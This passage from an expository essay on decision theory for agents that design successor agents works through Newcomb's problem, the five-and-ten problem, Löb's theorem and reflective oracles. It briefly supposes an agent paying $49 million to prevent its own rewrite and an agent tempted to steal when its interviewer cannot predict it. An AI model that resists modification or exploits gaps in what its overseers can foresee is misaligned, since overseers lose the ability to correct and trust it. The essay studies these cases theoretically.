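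The theorem also assumes that the machine is competent, which is what the parent wants to check. A machine that wrongly estimates the value of waiting at 0.95 would do badly on some goals that involve waiting, so the bound would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent merely acts consistently with its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The parent could use this to find the 0.95 estimate before building the machine, but it would need its own evidence about waiting to recognize that the estimate is wrong.

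The theorem also does not explain how an agent could learn about actions that nobody has tried. Richens and colleagues trained agents on data from a random policy in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, so the data included actions that a purposeful agent might have avoided. As the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sequence length, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

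The original theorem covers deterministic agents that observe the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be less than 1/2. Both versions assume the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other. A machine that has permanently replaced its program can't return to a state where it has the old one, so neither version applies to that kind of change.

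## Two test cases on which the approaches disagree

At the remote site, the four approaches mostly give a value of 0.5 for waiting in clear weather. Their answers differ much more when someone else has predicted what the offspring will do, or when the parent can predict it with certainty.

### Newcomb's problem for an offspring

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In a version adapted to offspring, a parent builds a machine that will face an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The machine can take both boxes or only the closed one. After the parent builds the machine, but before the machine chooses, a perfect predictor reads the machine's program. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the machine will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

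This machine's program takes both boxes, so the machine gets $1,000. The approaches give different values for leaving the open box:

| Approach | Value of leaving the open box | Assumption that produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | $0 | The prediction stays as it was |
| Change the program | $1,000,000 | The prediction changes with the program |
| Condition on the policy | $1,000,000 | The parent doesn't yet know the policy, and trusts the predictor |
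| Learn from rare random trials | Nearly $0 | The predictor knows how often the program leaves the open box, but not when |

In a causal graph of this case, arrows run from the parent's action to the prediction and to the machine's action, but none runs from the machine's action to the prediction. Setting the machine's action therefore leaves the closed box empty. An engineer could check this answer by waiting for the predictor to leave and then steering the machine's arm away from the open box. A programmer could check the $1,000,000 answer by loading a different program before the predictor arrives. Both answers are correct because the first is about changing only the machine's action and the second is about changing its program before the prediction.

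Conditioning gives $1,000,000 because the policy and the prediction always match. This reasoning can go wrong when a match does not come from the agent's influence. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that invests in a company and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher who is honest and a perfect predictor finds out whether there is a scandal, then asks the agent for $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay when asked. If the request arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal and refusing implies that there is one. An agent that conditions on its action therefore pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, although the payment has no effect on the scandal.

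A parent that conditions on the whole policy before any request arrives avoids this mistake. An offspring that would pay loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The example therefore counts against conditioning on an action after seeing the request, but not against the updateless conditioning that Demski and colleagues use.

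### What a learning offspring discovers

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their action. These learners estimate the reward of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that, given that policy, no other action would earn more than the actions the learner takes.

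Suppose the machine faces the boxes many times and leaves the open box with probability p. The predictor, who knows p, fills the closed box with the same probability. Leaving the open box then earns $1,000,000p on average, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. At p = 0.99, the averages are $990,000 and $991,000, so the machine learns to take both boxes more often. That lowers p, which lowers both averages. By the time p is 0.01, they are $10,000 and $11,000. The machine loses almost all of its earnings by acting on its estimates, even though they can be accurate at every stage.

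A machine that stops experimenting can settle on leaving the open box behind, because it never discovers the extra $1,000. The result also changes if the predictor foresees each individual choice, including the trials. Every trial of leaving the open box then earns $1,000,000 and every trial of taking both boxes earns $1,000, so the machine learns to leave the open box. This applies to the agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe if the predictor can run the agents' program, because they make each choice by auction instead of at random.

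Real systems can face a milder version of this problem. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks good. Once people know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, and careful driving then works less well than it did in the trials.

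### A worthwhile offspring that the proof rejects

Soares's proof compares an offspring with its fallback, and compares that fallback with the parent's own. Suppose the machine takes both boxes but its fallback is to take only the closed box, while the parent's fallback is worth $500. With values from interventions, the proof needs

$1,000 ≥ $0 ≥ $500.

The machine can prove that taking both boxes is at least as good as its fallback, but the fallback is worth less than the $500 the parent gets by not building the machine. The parent therefore can't approve the machine, although building it would have earned $1,000.

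If the parent instead takes its values from changes to the program, the proof needs $1,000 ≥ $1,000,000 ≥ $500, and this time the first inequality fails. The parent could approve a machine that behaves the same way but whose fallback is also to take both boxes, since $1,000 ≥ $1,000 ≥ $500. Whether the parent can approve a machine therefore depends on the fallback, even though the fallback doesn't change what either machine does.

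A parent that knows less about the machine may be able to approve it. Suppose the parent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the program leaves the open box. The closed box then has one chance in a thousand of being full, so the fallback is worth $1,000 under an intervention on the action, which is above $500. If the parent simulates the machine and finds that it takes both boxes, this value falls to $0 and the parent has to withdraw its approval. Yet nothing the parent learned from the simulation makes building the machine a worse choice than the parent's own fallback.

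The offspring's own reasoning can cost far more than the $500 the parent misses. A machine with the same fallback, but whose suggester never proposes anything, takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. A better suggester will propose taking both boxes, with a proof that this earns $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. If the verifier uses values from interventions, it accepts the proof. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the machine with the better suggester gets $999,000 less.

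If the verifier uses the values of program outputs, it needs a proof that $1,000 ≥ $1,000,000. No such proof exists in a sound theory, so the machine keeps its fallback. The parent can approve this machine because $1,000,000 ≥ $1,000,000 ≥ $500.

Soares's theorem remains true in all these cases. It compares the parent's own actions, and the parent acts before the predictor does. The theorem does not imply that the offspring does at least as well as a machine programmed to follow the fallback from the start.

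### Which offspring a causal decision theorist builds

A causal decision theorist who faced the boxes personally would take both, but one who builds a machine to face them will program it to leave the open box, because it will then receive $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Demski and colleagues consider it a kind of inconsistency for a decision theory to recommend switching to another one, and cite causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem as an example.

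Now suppose the predictor read the parent's program a year ago, worked out which machine the parent would build and what that machine would do, and filled the closed box accordingly. The predictor never reads the machine itself. A causal parent regards the contents of the box as settled. If the closed box contains B dollars, a machine that takes only that box gets B dollars and a machine that takes both gets B + 1,000, so the parent builds a machine that takes both. The predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty, so the machine gets $1,000. A parent that treats its own decision as the output of the program the predictor read would build a machine that takes only the closed box and get $1,000,000.

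A causal parent that doesn't know which kind of predictor its offspring will meet has reason to build an offspring that handles the two cases differently. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes such an offspring (CDT stands for causal decision theory). It leaves the open box if the predictor examined the offspring itself, and takes both boxes if the predictor examined its parent and inferred what the offspring would be like. It acts as if it controls events that are logically correlated with its actions, but only those that its creation could have caused. Any agents it builds also treat the moment of its creation as special, even if they are built much later.

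The date of the prediction does not matter in itself, because a predictor who fills the boxes next week from an old copy of the parent's program is still responding to something that the offspring's creation did not cause. Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. A researcher has an agent's original program and a virus that, if released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it always refuses to pay.

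If the agent would accept this rewrite, the researcher could infer that from the original program and would not release the virus. But a causal agent thinks its choice does not affect what the researcher infers from the old copy. If it is certain that the copy would decline the rewrite, it expects the virus to arrive either way. Refusing to pay would then cost $150 million and paying would cost $100 million, so the rewrite looks like a loss of $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite. Choosing whole policies in advance does not help if the agent still evaluates them causally.

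### A criterion for what changes with an action

When the predictor reads the machine itself, an experiment can measure either value, and the parent only has to decide whether "the machine follows its fallback" means moving this machine's arm or loading another program. If the predictor instead read the parent earlier, that choice does not settle the dispute, because the parties disagree about whether the parent should suppose that a year-old prediction would have been different.

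Comparing how much money each choice earns doesn't settle the disagreement either. Soares and Fallenstein note that many decision theorists think it rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself, even though both would do better if both cooperated. On that view, a one-time choice should not be judged by what would have happened if other people had had different expectations.

A criterion that lists which other facts would change with an action could settle the disagreement. Once the request has arrived, the scandal matches the agent's choice as perfectly as the prediction matches the machine's choice, so correlation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. To lead an agent to leave the open box and refuse the researcher, the criterion must list the prediction but not the scandal. "Whatever depends on the same computation" does this, because the predictor works out what the program will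 do and the scandal has nothing to do with the program. But there is no accepted account of which computations count as the same.

### An action the offspring will certainly not take

The second case has no predictor except the parent. A machine will choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it gets the bill it takes. The parent runs the machine's program in advance and learns that it will take the $5. Anyone watching can see that the $10 bill is worth $10, but only some of the approaches give this answer:

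| Approach | Value of taking the $10 | Assumption or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | $10 | The graph has the right value for an action that never occurs |
| Change the program | $10 | The parent loads another program and nothing else reads the old one |
| Condition on the policy | Undefined | The parent gives this policy probability zero |
| Learn from experience | No estimate | The machine has never taken the $10 |

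Conditioning can fail even if the program is never run. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ordinary probability distribution gives every logical truth probability 1. An ideal reasoner that knows the program and its input therefore already knows the output.

Replacing conditional probability with logical implication lets the parent prove conflicting payoffs for an action the machine does not take, because an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. The parent can prove both "if the machine takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if the machine takes the $10, it gets $1,000".

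### How a program can prove that $10 is worth nothing

The machine can also undervalue the $10 in its own reasoning, without anyone running its program in advance. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, a program searches for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 if it runs out of time.

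Let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. Given enough time, the program will find a proof of S:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The program doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The theory that the program uses can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves S itself.

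The program takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worth nothing, and that proof relies on the program not taking the $10. Everything the program proves is true, so further reasoning won't reveal an error.

The example depends partly on the rule that the program takes the $5 if it finds a proof. A program that acted on the first proof it found about both bills would probably take the $10, because the correct proof is very short. Demski and Garrabrant reply that misleading proofs can be short too. If the surroundings become harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer, while a proof that relies on the program's own choice stays about the same length.

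Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, shows that fallbacks can bring this problem into the design of successor agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents avoid it because they have to prove something only about the action they take. An agent that looks for any action worth at least $7 avoids it for the same reason. But suppose that, to avoid doing worse than its fallback, an agent takes the fallback, the $10, unless it can prove that another action is worth more. It may prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and that following its fallback yields $1. It then takes the $5, which is worse than its fallback, and the second statement is vacuously true because the agent doesn't follow the fallback. Fallenstein notes that this can happen even when the agent's proof system is sound.

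The five-and-ten problem arises for the parent even without Löb's theorem. Suppose the machine's fallback is to take the $10, its program takes the $5, and the parent's own fallback is worth $7. The parent can prove "if the machine takes the $10, it gets at most $5", which seems to show that the machine does at least as well as its fallback. The parent can also prove "if the machine takes the $10, it gets at least $7", which seems to show that the machine's fallback is at least as good as the parent's. Together, these appear to justify building a machine worth $5 instead of keeping $7.

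A sound theory does not prove that 5 ≥ 7, because both statements depend on the false assumption that the machine takes the $10. The mistake occurs only if the parent's designer uses the two "if" statements as values in the same comparison. The function EU′ in Fallenstein and Soares's proof prevents this by giving the action a single number x. No x satisfies 5 ≥ x ≥ 7, so the proof correctly fails. But the parent can't learn from EU′ that x should be 10.

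A parent that can simulate its offspring at every observation could skip the fallback. It knows that this machine is worth $5 and that its own alternative is worth $7, so it shouldn't build. It still needs the value of the $10 to decide whether to change the machine's choice. It also needs the fallback if it can predict the offspring at only some observations.

### The remedies and their costs

**Intervention.** Setting the action to "take the $10" gives $10, however certain the parent is that the machine will take the $5. This remedy also works when agents predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device that tells a program whether the probability that another program returns 1 is above or below a given threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the device may answer at random. A program that asks what it will return and then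 does the opposite would cause a contradiction if the answers were always definite. With this device, it can return 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agents that use the device and choose by causal interventions can reason about each other without looping forever, and they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

However, Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent already has a function giving the outcome of every action. The function has to match the real world only at the action the agent takes. A function that assigns $5 to the $5 bill and $0 to the $10 bill causes the machine to take the $5, so it meets this requirement even though its value for the $10 bill is wrong. Intervention therefore protects the parent from a misleading proof, but someone still has to supply the correct value for the $10 bill.

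Someone also has to decide what counts as the action. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a detailed description of a machine contains transistors but no single node called "action". Some choices may take more computation and overheat the machine, and a graph that sets the final movement directly would miss this effect. A machine that relies on interventions can also lose $999,000 when it faces a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem.

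**Occasional random actions.** If the machine sometimes chooses at random, taking the $10 has a positive probability, and the machine can learn what it is worth. A machine that normally takes the $10 but takes the $5 1% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per choice. This loss is small, but as in the previous section, random trials can be disastrous when an action is irreversible.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment. Otherwise, it could treat experiments as a special case and fail to apply their results to its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do. A parent may also need to be uncertain about what the machine will do. If the machine gets its random numbers from a formula and the parent knows the starting value, the parent can again predict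 every choice, and it assigns probability zero to the actions the machine won't take on a given occasion.

Vladimir Slepnev's "playing chicken", which Fallenstein lists among the solutions for agents that use proofs, works in a similar way. If an agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. So if the agent's theory is sound, its search can't find such a proof, and the agent can't use one to undervalue the $10. But this protects only the agent's own reasoning, because a parent that runs the program to the end can still prove which bill the machine leaves behind.

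Random trials also measure the effect of an unexpected action, which may differ from the effect of a regular one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants a guard who would never steal. A rare, random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer can't predict it or regards it as an anomaly. The agent would be wrong to infer that it could adopt a policy of stealing, because the interviewer would not hire an agent with that policy. The machine that learns to take both boxes makes the same kind of mistake.

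**Keeping the parent ignorant.** If the parent doesn't run the program, it can give both choices a positive probability and condition on either one. Demski and colleagues rely on such ignorance when they treat "I do a" as a statement that an agent can be unsure about. If the offspring is much smarter than its parent, the parent loses nothing by this, because it couldn't have predicted the choice anyway. If the offspring is a simple machine, the parent gives up its most direct check, since running the program might have shown that the machine takes the wrong bill.

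Uncertainty about what the machine will do doesn't guarantee sensible values either, because the values depend on why the machine would depart from its program. Suppose the parent knows the program takes the $5, but allows for a one in a million chance that a cosmic ray damages the circuits. A damaged machine takes the $10 and then causes $100 of harm. Conditional on the machine taking the $10, the parent expects a loss of $90, however rare such damage is. If an independent random draw were the only reason for taking the $10, the value would be $10, again however rare the draw was.

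In Soares and Fallenstein's version of this problem, an agent almost always takes a bad action and takes the best one only after a cosmic ray hits it. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it also supposes that it is damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the best action may look worse than the bad one. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent only 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

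### A theorem for parents that can predict their offspring

Everyone agrees that the $10 bill in the second case is worth $10. The difficulty is finding a general method by which a parent that knows the machine will take the $5 can reach this answer. Demski and Garrabrant explain why the answer looks easy from outside. Someone who describes the problem and then tries different agents in it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and this separation is most of what a solution requires. A parent can often do the same by trying other programs in its offspring's place, but this is harder if other parts of the world contain copies or predictions of the offspring.

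To settle the case, we would need a theorem about a parent that has already run its offspring's program. The theorem would have to state when the parent assigns the right values to actions with probability zero, and show that a parent with those values approves the offspring only if forcing another action would not be better. Demski and colleagues' third theorem doesn't do this, because it uses conditional values that are undefined for a parent that already knows its offspring's action. Fallenstein and colleagues let agents predict each other, but take the values of untaken actions as given. A complete theorem would also have to include an answer to Newcomb's problem, because a parent that knows its machine will take both boxes must still decide whether leaving the open box is worth $0 or $1,000,000.
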